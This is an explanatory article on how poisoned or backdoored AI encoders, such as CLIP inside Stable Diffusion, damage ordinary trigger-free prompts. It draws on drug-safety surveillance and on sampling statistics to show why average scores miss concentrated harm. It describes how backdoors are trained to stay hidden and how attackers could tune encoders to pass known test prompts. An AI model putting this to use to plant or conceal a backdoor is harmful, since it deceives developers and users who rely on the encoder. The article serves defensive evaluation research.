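# Measuring the Collateral Damage of Poisoned AI Encoders: Lessons from Drug-Safety Surveillance

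## Drug side effects, poisoned encoders and how each is tested

An encoder is a model that turns text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's meaning, so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Image generators, search engines and classifiers use embeddings as input. Many developers build on encoders downloaded from model-sharing sites, so anyone who has tampered with one of those encoders can influence what they build. Security researchers call this tampering poisoning. They have mostly judged poisoned encoders by how reliably the attack works and how well the encoder performs on average for everyone else. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, reported a harm that both measures can miss, which is that ordinary inputs can lose part of their meaning when that meaning is close to the attacker's target.

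Drug companies and regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A clinical trial can show that a medicine works but miss some of its harms, so they added laboratory screens, reporting systems and long follow-up studies. Whether those methods work for encoders depends on how closely the two problems match.

### A text encoder inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, passes a user's prompt to a text encoder called CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. CLIP splits the prompt into tokens (short pieces of text) and turns them into an embedding. Another model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, using the embedding to guide each step. This second model never receives the prompt itself, so if the embedding of "a black and white photo of a cat" has shifted, the model generates the picture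 from the shifted embedding.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used one text encoder. Newer generators combine several, with two in FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1 (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Tuning Just Enough*). The same paper found that an attacker often needs to alter only some of a generator's encoders.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model so that it appears when a chosen trigger is present. In Chen and Zhu's main example, the trigger is the character "6" and the attacker's target is a style, black-and-white photography. A prompt containing the trigger produces a black-and-white picture, whatever the user wanted. A trigger-free input is any input without the "6". The attack comes from *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022). Its training procedure rewards the altered encoder for moving triggered prompts to the attacker's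 target. It also rewards the encoder for leaving ordinary prompts where the original encoder put them, because a visibly broken encoder would give the attack away.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's chosen result. This is simple to count for a classifier, because each triggered image either receives the attacker's label or does not. *SemPurify* (2026), a paper on defences, scores its classifiers this way. For an image generator, a person or a model has to judge whether each picture shows the intended effect, and any errors in that judgement affect the ASR. Struppek and colleagues thought a success rate was a poor fit for image generators, so they measured how close triggered prompts came to the target, both in the embeddings and in the finished images. Later papers kept the rate and automated the judging. *BlackMirror* (2026) uses a vision-language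 model to decide whether the intended effect is in the image. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) uses both an automatic similarity score and human verdicts on 100 random images per model, with one annotator per image.

A clean score is average performance on ordinary test inputs. Struppek and colleagues used several. They checked how closely the generated images resembled real ones as a collection, and how accurately CLIP could still sort photographs into standard categories (the clean version managed 69.82%, and poisoning cost little). They also ran 10,000 captions through the clean and the poisoned encoder and averaged the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ this is

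$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

That last score is a little circular, because the training procedure rewards similarity to the original encoder on ordinary prompts. A high average on fresh captions confirms that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that no particular group of prompts suffered. The usual definition of success may have discouraged people from looking further. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes a successful attack as one that maximises ASR while preserving performance on clean data, so an author who has shown both has met the definition.

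Collateral damage is loss of correct meaning or function on trigger-free inputs, caused by poisoning. In Chen and Zhu's example a user asks for a black-and-white photo of a cat, with no trigger in the prompt, and gets a colour picture. To measure such a shift they define a semantic drift score (SDS) for each prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\big).$$

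Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ and $f_{\text{poisoned}}$ are the clean and poisoned encoders. The calculation uses the same quantities as the 2022 clean score, but Chen and Zhu sorted the prompts differently. They compared prompts from the target's semantic neighbourhood, a group of inputs with closely related meanings ("grayscale photo", "monochrome photo"), with control prompts unrelated to the target. The calculation also needs a reference encoder, a trusted clean version, which someone with only a suspect download may not have.

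Two related ideas are easy to confuse with this one. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses "collateral damage" to mean that the trigger, when present, also works on kinds of input the attacker didn't intend to affect. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests text-generating models without the trigger, measuring how often the attacker's target appears across 100 clean prompts per setting. The rate was close to zero in nearly every setting, and in the exception the model was complying with harmful prompts, but not because of the backdoor. This is good evidence that the backdoor does not fire by accident, but the check does not measure lost meaning. In the cat example, it would pass a colour picture because the attacker's black-and-white style is absent.

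### Efficacy and harm in medicine

An efficacy trial gives some patients a drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment, then compares the groups on an endpoint chosen in advance, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* defines an adverse drug reaction as an unwanted or harmful reaction to a drug that the right patient took correctly, at the recommended dose and for its intended purpose. The article attributes about 16.5% of in-patient hospital admissions in the UK to such reactions.

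Trials record adverse reactions too, but only those that occur among the people enrolled. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024) that pre-approval studies generally have no more than 3,000 participants and tend to leave out patients with several illnesses, patients on other medicines, and the youngest and oldest. Some harms are therefore found only once a drug is in general use, as happened with heart-valve damage from the French diabetes drug benfluorex. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. Much of its daily work concerns signals, which are evidence that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation but does not prove the harm.

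### The comparison, piece by piece

Chen and Zhu describe the damage geometrically, as a local warping of the embedding space. They do not use the drug-safety model, and their findings do not support the medical comparison, so each part of it needs its own justification.

| Drug safety | Poisoned encoder | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | The alteration to the encoder's weights (the numbers that training sets) | Well: both act on every user, wanted or not |
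| Efficacy endpoint | ASR | In form only: success belongs to the attacker |
| Average results in a trial population | Clean score | Well: either can hide harm to a small group |
| Adverse reaction under correct use | Collateral damage on trigger-free inputs | Well |
| Placebo group | Reference encoder | Better than in medicine: the same input can go through both versions |
| Target molecule | The attacker's chosen output | Poorly: the word "target" changes meaning |
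| Pharmacovigilance | Monitoring of deployed encoders | In principle: users must first notice that something is wrong |

The alteration to the encoder's weights is a better counterpart to the drug than the trigger is. The trigger sets off the effect that researchers study, but collateral damage occurs without it. The altered weights process every prompt from every user, so exposure begins with the first ordinary request.

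ASR resembles an efficacy endpoint in a drug trial, since researchers define the intended effect beforehand and count how often it occurs. But a patient in a trial hopes for a good result on the endpoint, whereas an ASR of 100% is the worst result for the user of a poisoned encoder. Drug regulators spend much of their effort weighing benefits against risks, but here there is no benefit to weigh, because both the intended and the collateral effects harm the user. High ASR and low drift in a table of attacks are therefore signs not of a good product but of an attack that works and is hard to notice.

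One exception is using the same technique to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity, which Struppek and colleagues point out can stop a generator from producing explicit images. A company that did this would want the effect, perhaps with its users' approval, so any damage to neighbouring prompts would be a side effect in the ordinary medical sense.

### Is the damage "off-target"?

"Off-target" is probably the wrong word for harm that the attacker did not plan. The glossary in *Discriminating evidence* (Heal, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines an on-target effect as one that comes through the molecule that gives the drug its therapeutic effect, such as a receptor or an enzyme, and an off-target effect as one that comes through some other molecule. A drug's harmful side effects can therefore be on-target.

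A drug can cause harm through its intended target in at least two ways, according to *Considerations in the Preclinical Assessment of the Safety of Antisense Oligonucleotides*. The intended effect may be too strong, as when a diabetes treatment pushes blood sugar too low. Or the drug may provoke a bad response in a tissue it was never meant to treat. For example, cancer drugs that block EGFR, a receptor through which tumour cells receive growth signals, cause a rash because healthy skin also depends on EGFR. *Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* offers the rule of thumb that on-target toxicities tend to occur across a whole class of drugs, as the rash does, while off-target ones depend on the particular compound. Osimertinib, an EGFR inhibitor, can harm the heart, but gefitinib, another EGFR inhibitor, does not show the same effect.

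Pharmacologists use "on-target" and "off-target" inconsistently. *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the EGFR rash in a table of off-target toxicities but, in the same row, attributes it to EGFR inhibition in the skin. The glossary *Medicinal polypharmacology* reserves "on-target effect" for intended effects, which leaves the rash without an obvious name. The distinction still worth keeping is whether an effect arises through the drug's intended target or another route, because the remedies differ. *The Missing Enzymes* notes that toxicity from a drug's primary activity can be hard to eliminate, whereas laboratory profiling is a practical way to find and reduce off-target activity.

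Chen and Zhu found that the poisoned encoder's drift was concentrated around the attacker's target, while control prompts barely moved. This resembles a drug acting on the right molecule in the wrong tissue, since the change that pulls triggered prompts towards black-and-white photography also seems to disturb ordinary prompts that were already close to that style. On-target harm from an overdose is a much weaker match, because too much of the intended effect would give black-and-white pictures to people who wanted colour, and the reported failure is the opposite.

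The class rule also fits badly. Under it, every attack aimed at black-and-white photography should cause the damage, but Chen and Zhu report little harm to ordinary prompts from an attack with that target that changed only a single token's embedding. The method of poisoning evidently matters as well as the target, which resembles osimertinib's heart problem more than the rash. Neither "on-target" nor "off-target" therefore fits encoders well. "On-target" describes where the damage lies, but how it arises needs separate evidence. "Collateral damage" is the safer term for encoders, with "off-target" left to pharmacology.

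The habit of searching in two places still carries over. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* (Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues, 2024) describes an international guideline on cancer risk from medicines, which treats the biology of the drug's target and the drug's activity on other molecules as two of six separate factors. For an encoder, that would mean testing many prompts close to the attacker's target and a broad panel of prompts elsewhere. The broad panel is less developed. Chen and Zhu's control prompts for the style attacks used neutral words such as "photo" and "image", so the small drift on those prompts is reassuring about generic requests but provides little evidence about other specific styles or subjects.

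A drug company knows its drug's target, and Chen and Zhu knew theirs because they had planted the backdoor. A developer who downloads a suspect encoder does not know what the attacker was after, or whether there was an attacker, and so cannot begin with the neighbourhood most likely to show damage. That developer has to rely mostly on the broad panel, even if the damage turns out to cluster tightly around a target.

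### Algorithmovigilance

People in medicine have already proposed applying drug-safety methods to AI. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then led the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, coined the word "algorithmovigilance". He defined it at a policy forum in December 2019, according to the institute's news item *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), though later authors usually date it to his 2021 commentary in *JAMA Network Open*. The definition that lasted, given in the institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), covers the "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare". Embí argued, as Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?* reports, that even a late-stage trial with thousands of patients misses some adverse events, and that algorithms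 need the same follow-up once they leave the setting where their developers tested them. By April 2024, he was presenting a working example at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, with a governance structure, adverse-event reporting and a response team, in *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024).

Balendran and colleagues turned the analogy into five principles.

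1. Post-approval evaluation. Drug manufacturers file periodic safety updates after approval. AI systems would likewise face fresh tests on data from later dates, other institutions and other clinical settings.
2. Case reporting. Patients, carers, clinicians and manufacturers can all report a suspected drug reaction. A report about an AI system would add the software version, the processing steps and the events leading up to the error.
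3. Data standardisation. A shared dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, lets analysts pool reports from many places. AI developers lack common standards of this kind.
4. Causality assessment. Doctors may stop a drug to see whether the reaction fades, and sometimes restart it to see whether the reaction returns. Investigators of an AI fault would reproduce the error and then test the system's components separately.
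5. Dissemination. European drug documentation lists reactions by frequency, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 patients) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000), and by patient group. An AI system would come with a similar sheet.

Of the drug-safety methods, causality assessment transfers best to encoders. An engineer can replace the suspect encoder with a reference encoder, leave the rest of the generator untouched, run the same prompt with the same random seed, and then switch back. Restarting the suspect encoder takes only a few seconds of computing, whereas restarting a drug can endanger a patient. Case reporting looks much harder to transfer, because a user who asks for a black-and-white image and gets colour will probably reword the prompt and move on without learning that the product contains a text encoder.

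The idea has since spread. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treats algorithmovigilance as an established term covering complaints, user behaviour and performance in subgroups as well as technical faults. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts pharmacovigilance to the most capable general-purpose AI models and asks for separate baselines for different groups of users, because aggregate baselines obscure anomalies in particular populations. An encoder's semantic neighbourhoods need separate baselines for the same reason.

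Balendran and colleagues also note that developers can update a model far more easily than a drug, and that a model's performance depends on more features of its surroundings. They don't list sabotage as a difference, and the sources of error they describe, such as poor data, faulty devices and unskilled operators, are all accidental. But someone who poisons an encoder wants it to pass inspection. While a drug molecule behaves the same way whichever assay the toxicologist picks, an attacker who knows the test prompts can train the encoder to do well on those specific prompts.

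## Why average scores and small samples miss concentrated harm

A tester can miss collateral damage even if the attacker hasn't tried to game the test. The test sample may contain no damaged prompts, or so few that their losses barely change an average that includes thousands of undamaged ones. The encoder may also do better on some other inputs, so that the gains cancel the losses. Testing more prompts makes the sample more likely to include damaged ones, but averaging the scores can still hide the damage.

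### Samples with no affected case

Suppose a drug causes a certain reaction in a fraction $p$ of patients, and a trial enrols $n$ of them. Each patient escapes the reaction with probability $1-p$, so if the patients' outcomes are independent, all $n$ escape with probability $(1-p)^n$. A trial that records no reactions doesn't show that $p$ is zero. It does make high values of $p$ implausible, and statisticians usually draw the line at the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

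$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if no event turns up in $n$ cases, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about $3/n$. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* gives the exact bound, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is safer for very small samples. With 100 patients, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%.

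For a reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 1,500 patients, the chance of seeing none is about 22%. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* used the same calculation for a reaction rate of 0.079% and got about 3,800 patients. The study planned to enrol 20,000 because it also aimed to estimate the rate and look for risk factors, and a single case is little use for either.

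The arithmetic is the same for prompts. If a poisoned encoder damages 1 prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing no damaged prompts ($0.999^{300}\approx0.74$), so even a careful tester would probably find nothing wrong. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the tester would need a sample of about 3,000.

A tester can include a damaged prompt in a sample and still not recognise the damage. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of a painkiller, reports that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver problems were expected in that population even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group of similar size. Clean encoders also misread some prompts, so a tester who finds a few bad pictures needs to run the same prompts through a reference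 encoder before blaming the poisoning.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but its bounds are looser there because each subgroup contains fewer prompts. Suppose 3,000 random prompts all pass, which puts the overall failure rate below about 0.1%. If 1% of prompts concern monochrome photography, the sample contains about 30 of them, and the bound for that neighbourhood is about 10%. If only 0.1% do, the sample contains about three, and the exact formula gives a bound of 63%. All 3,000 prompts could therefore pass even if the encoder ruined more than half of all requests for monochrome pictures. Someone who knew which neighbourhood to check could lower its bound to 1% with 300 prompts, whereas random sampling would need about 300,000 prompts to collect that many.

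The bound is an upper limit and can be far above the true rate. In their guidance, regulators nevertheless tell companies to use $3/n$ when they assign a frequency to a reaction discovered only after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* notes that the results can be paradoxical. For a drug tested on 300 people, the calculation gives 1 in 100, even if the reaction affects only 1 in 100,000. Similarly, a tester who finds no damage in 300 prompts has no basis for reporting a 1% failure rate.

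### Dilution and cancellation

Even a sample that contains damaged prompts can give no sign of them if the tester reports only an average. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, work through the arithmetic for image classifiers that someone has repaired after a backdoor attack. Take a classifier with $C$ classes, the same number of test images in each, and accuracy $a_c$ on class $c$. Its overall accuracy is

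$$\bar a=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_c.$$

If accuracy on one of $C$ classes falls by $d$ and the others don't change, the average accuracy across classes falls by $d/C$. With 100 classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class lowers the average by half a point.

That derivation does not depend on the repair. When groups differ in size, a loss in one group lowers the average by that group's share of the inputs multiplied by its loss. So if cosine similarity to the clean encoder's embedding falls by 0.10 for 1 prompt in 1,000, the mean falls by $0.001\times0.10=0.0001$. A mean of 0.9800 becomes 0.9799, and both appear as 0.980 in a paper that rounds to three decimal places.

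Struppek and colleagues' similarity check averaged over 10,000 captions. If 1 caption in 1,000 were damaged, a sample that large would almost certainly include some, and about ten on average. If each damaged caption lost 0.10 in similarity, the mean would fall by 0.0001. But if similarity varied from caption to caption with a standard deviation of 0.02, the random error in the mean would be about $0.02/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.0002$, twice that shift. The damaged captions would score about five standard deviations below the rest, so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, someone who sorted them and read the lowest-scoring captions would probably find the damage in the same data.

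Gains in some classes can hide a loss of any size in another when accuracy is averaged. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with 100 test images in each, and gets 90 of each right before the poisoning. Afterwards it gets 80 right in one class and 100 in the other. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but one class now has twice as many errors. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect in a repaired model, whose overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points while accuracy on its worst class fell by about 25 points.

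SDS is never negative, and any change in an embedding's direction adds to it, so damage can't be cancelled out in the average. Accuracy and image quality can rise or fall, so gains can cancel losses in their averages, and unaffected cases can also dilute those losses. However, SDS also rises with harmless shifts and even improvements.

Breaking an average down by class reveals concentrated harm only if the harm is concentrated in particular classes. Suppose 2% of the photographs in every class are black and white, and accuracy falls by 50 points on those alone. A class-by-class table would show a drop of only 1 point in each class, while a table that separated black-and-white from colour photographs would show the full 50-point drop.

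### What approval trials leave out

Drug regulators accept in advance that approval trials will miss rare harms. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out an international guideline for drugs that people take long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Companies would treat about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. They are not expected to characterise reactions rarer than about 1 in 1,000. The guideline also applies the rule of three: if none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious reaction, the true rate is probably no higher than 3%.

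Many medicines reach the market with less evidence than that. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new medicines*, looked at 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted how many people had received at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for the rest. About half of the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people. The yearly median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Vaccines were an exception, with a median of 9,772.

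| Sample | Size | Upper 95% bound if no case appears | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm entirely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients treated for a year, guideline minimum | 100 | 3% | 90% |
| Small random set of prompts | 300 | 1% | 74% |
| Median orphan medicine | 333 | 0.9% | 72% |
| Median non-orphan medicine | 1,787 | 0.17% | 17% |
| Larger random set of prompts | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Median vaccine | 9,772 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

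Even a large trial can miss harm if it ends too soon. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared early and later reports from 99 trials of cancer drugs. In the early reports, the odds of a severe adverse event were 1.09 times as high on the new drug as on the comparison treatment. In the later reports, they were 1.29 times as high. Comparing each trial with itself gave a smaller rise, of about 10%. The analysis left out 230 trials that had no published update, so the result may not hold for cancer drugs in general, but it suggests that early reports understate the harm. In an extreme case, *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) records that synthetic salmon calcitonin was on the Canadian market for more than 21 years before it was withdrawn over cancers.

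This limit applies poorly to encoders. Harm doesn't build up in an encoder's weights, so a prompt that works today will work in five years if nobody changes the software. But people do change the software. A developer may attach a new image generator to an old encoder, and users may also start asking for things nobody requested during testing.

Trials also leave people out in ways other than their entry rules. Lexchin notes that run-in periods before some trials can weed out people who tolerate a drug badly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* that patients in ordinary care may also miss doses or receive the drug for an unapproved purpose. For a group that a trial excludes, the $n$ in the rule of three is zero, however many other people take part. Test captions could have the same gap if the people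 who wrote them rarely mentioned a style that users often request.

A second trial with different patients might fill some of these gaps, but these are becoming less common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that 59.1% of new US drugs approved in 2016 had three or more supporting trials, while 69.4% of those approved in 2024 had only one.

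Finally, investigators can't count outcomes they don't measure. When a report says a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A trial can count damaged heart valves only if someone images the valves, as one trial of benfluorex did. Tests of image quality can also miss errors they don't measure. A sharp, realistic colour photograph of a cat scores well for realism even if the user asked for black and white, and scoring more images for realism wouldn't reveal the error.

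### How often safety problems appear after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety event. The 123 events included 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications to doctors or the public. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

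A newer and larger study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat lower rate. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2%) had a safety action by the end of 2024. The rate is probably lower in part because the most recent of those drugs had been on the market for only about five years. Drugs approved after a 2007 law strengthened the FDA's safety powers also had fewer actions in their first five years (14.4% against 20.7%), although that difference could be due to chance.

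The share of drugs with safety problems after approval depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) included ordinary additions to the label's warnings and reported a share of 69.2%, or 36 of 52 cancer drugs. Only six of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Lexchin counted only withdrawals and found that 4.2% of 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 were withdrawn. Half of the withdrawn drugs had no earlier serious warning.

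All four studies count decisions by regulators, which depend on how hard regulators look for harm as well as on how much harm there is. The studies support the view that approval trials routinely miss harms serious enough to act on. But they can't be used to estimate how many downloaded encoders damage ordinary prompts, because nobody has followed a comparable population of encoders.

### Does damage to 1 prompt in 1,000 matter?

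A harm rare enough to escape a sample of 300 can still affect many people when a system is widely used. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low to worry a hobbyist who writes 200 prompts a month, since it means one bad picture every five months. At the same rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would produce 1,000 bad pictures a day. Drugs also reach many people quickly. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* warns that a much larger population may take a drug soon after approval, in settings unlike the trials. Rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory, was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada the year before its withdrawal over heart problems, according to Lexchin. If 2 million people take a drug that causes a reaction in 1 of every 1,000 users, about 2,000 of them will have the reaction.

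Large totals don't fully answer the objection, because a clean encoder also makes mistakes. If it misreads 5% of prompts, the service already produces 50,000 bad pictures a day, and another 1,000 adds only 2%. The stronger answer is that the extra failures are all in one kind of request. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 asks for a monochrome picture, which comes to 2,000 a day. If all 1,000 extra failures are among them, the failure rate for those requests rises from 5% to more than half, making the service nearly useless to anyone who works mainly in black and white.

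Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A user who gets an unwanted colour image of a cat can try again. If the same encoder feeds a search engine, a user whose query has drifted may get plausible results and never learn that better ones existed.

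## Controlled experiments on clean and poisoned encoders

A researcher who knows the attacker's target can test the prompts most likely to be harmed instead of relying on an average. Chen and Zhu did this for several published attacks, changing only the encoder and checking whether outputs changed more for prompts near the target than for unrelated ones. Their results are good evidence that one attack damaged responses to ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures, but weaker evidence that poisoning does this in general or that retraining without an attack would not have done the same.

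### Attacks and prompts

Most of the results come from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the version of the Rickrolling attack that adds an attribute to a picture without changing its subject. Chen and Zhu retrained only the text encoder, so the rest of the generator was identical in every comparison. Their three targets were black-and-white photography, blur and dogs.

The 120 related prompts for the black-and-white attack combined 20 subjects, such as a woman, a lake and a robot, with six descriptions: "black and white photo", the same phrase with hyphens, "grayscale photo", "monochrome photo", "black and white image" and "grayscale image". The 120 control prompts combined the same subjects with neutral descriptions, such as "photo" or "studio photo". The blur attack had its own six descriptions, such as "motion blur photo" and "out-of-focus photo". For the dog attack, 20 kinds of dog, such as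 a puppy and a husky, replaced the general subjects.

The clean and poisoned generators started each pair of pictures from the same random noise (the same seed). Otherwise, a difference between two pictures of a cat could come from the noise rather than the poisoning.

The study also covers three other attacks. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed that doctored training images can make a generator draw cats when users ask for dogs. The ordinary word "dog" sets off the effect, so the attack has no hidden trigger. Chen and Zhu used a simple form of it, with 100 mislabelled photographs of pets, and then tested requests for cats. Noisy Alignment, from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), plants poisoned images in an image encoder's training data, which makes it a test of whether the damage also occurs without text. The third attack trains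 a single token's embedding and freezes the rest of the text encoder.

### Measuring drift and mismatch

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the semantic drift score (SDS) works. Suppose the clean encoder gives a prompt the embedding $(3,4)$ and the poisoned encoder gives it $(4,3)$. Both have length 5, so

$$\cos=\frac{3\times4+4\times3}{5\times5}=0.96,\qquad \mathrm{SDS}=1-0.96=0.04.$$

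Since SDS can rise without any harm to the picture, Chen and Zhu also had an untouched copy of CLIP score how well each picture matched its prompt, and subtracted the clean generator's score from the poisoned generator's:

$$\Delta s(x)=s(x,I_{\text{poisoned}})-s(x,I_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and each $I$ is a picture. If the clean generator's picture for "a black and white photo of a cat" scores 0.30 and the poisoned generator's scores 0.25, then $\Delta s=-0.05$. A negative value means the poisoned generator followed the prompt less well.

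CLIP's scores have no common scale across prompts, so a score of 0.25 may indicate a good match for one prompt and a poor match for another. CLIP can also miss errors in how a picture combines its parts. For these reasons, Chen and Zhu compared the whole distribution of $\Delta s$ for related prompts with the distribution for controls instead of setting a pass mark.

### Large drift for styles, little for dogs

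In the black-and-white attack, the mean SDS of related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls. The ratio was 3.17 for blur and 1.50 for dogs. Prompts containing the trigger moved furthest, as the attacker intended, while most control prompts barely moved.

A ratio leaves out the size of the drift. Means of 0.0943 and 0.0100 give 9.43, and so do means of 0.00943 and 0.00100, although the second pair might not visibly change a picture. A mean also depends heavily on extreme values. Chen and Zhu describe the drift as systematic across related prompts, but they also found that a few of those prompts moved much further than the rest. Drift can be both systematic and uneven, and the ratio of the medians would show how much the typical prompt contributes to the 9.43.

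The pictures changed too. For black-and-white prompts, $\Delta s$ reached −0.10, which is a third of a typical score of 0.30, while the controls stayed close to zero. The figure of −0.10 is how far the distribution extends, and the typical loss was smaller. To compare the groups, Chen and Zhu used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{related}}-\overline{\Delta s}_{\text{control}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2/n_r+\sigma_c^2/n_c}}.$$

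The $\sigma^2$ terms are the two groups' variances and the $n$ terms are their sizes. The result was $t=-3.61$. If the groups had the same mean, the probability of a difference at least that large would be below 0.001.

The t-value also gives a rough effect size. If each group contributed 120 values, the means differed by about $3.61\times\sqrt{2/120}\approx0.47$ standard deviations. With roughly bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen black-and-white prompt would have a worse $\Delta s$ than a randomly chosen control about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the attack had no such effect. The difference is real but moderate, and it fits a pattern in which many black-and-white requests still work and some fail badly.

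The dog attack gave $t=0.21$ and $p=0.83$, so there was no sign of a general loss. The same calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.23 to +0.28 standard deviations for the difference. The test therefore rules out an effect as large as the black-and-white one, but it could have missed a smaller loss of 0.2 standard deviations. With 120 prompts in each group, the chance of detecting a loss of that size is only about one in three. Raising it to 80% would take about 390 prompts per group.

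Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that the dog attack did severe damage to some prompts, because the related prompts did worse than the controls in the lower tail.

| Value of $\Delta s$ that marks off the | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog prompts | −0.0185 | −0.0261 | −0.0415 |
| Controls | −0.0126 | −0.0229 | −0.0423 |
| Dog prompts minus controls | −0.0059 | −0.0032 | +0.0008 |

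The gap shrinks further into the tail, and at 1% the controls did slightly worse. If there was one picture per prompt, the 1% figures depend on only one or two prompts in each group. These numbers are weak evidence of special damage to dogs. However, prompts unrelated to the attack also had losses of about 0.04, which is a useful baseline for the black-and-white losses. Those were much larger, near 0.10.

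Drift and damage therefore don't always occur together. Dog prompts drifted 50% more than controls, but their pictures matched the prompts about as well as the controls' did. A screening programme that used only SDS could flag changes that no user would notice.

### The other three attacks

Nightshade produced the same order of drift as the black-and-white attack. Prompts with the attacked word drifted most, requests for cats less and controls least. Pictures of cats also matched their prompts less well than before. This is a little surprising, because the attack teaches the generator to draw cats when asked for dogs, which doesn't require drawing cats badly. But retraining on 100 photographs from one collection of pets might change how the generator draws cats even if every label were correct.

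The Noisy Alignment attack targeted the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Chen and Zhu found that pictures of other birds drifted slightly more than pictures of lorikeets, and that both drifted more than unrelated pictures. This suggests that drift near a target isn't limited to text encoders, but the result has two problems.

The directions in an embedding have no fixed meaning, so two encoders can represent the same relationships in rotated coordinates. Chen and Zhu therefore rotated one encoder's embeddings to match the other's as closely as possible on unrelated control images. If they then scored those same images, the controls had an advantage, because the rotation was chosen to make the two encoders agree on them. A fair comparison would fit the rotation on one set of controls and score a different set.

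The other problem is that the poisoned encoder is trained on different data from the clean one, and two encoders trained on different data can differ in many ways even if neither is poisoned. Comparing two separately trained clean encoders would show how much the embeddings of bird pictures shift without poisoning. The experiment also measures only embeddings, so it doesn't show that the poisoned encoder became worse at recognising birds.

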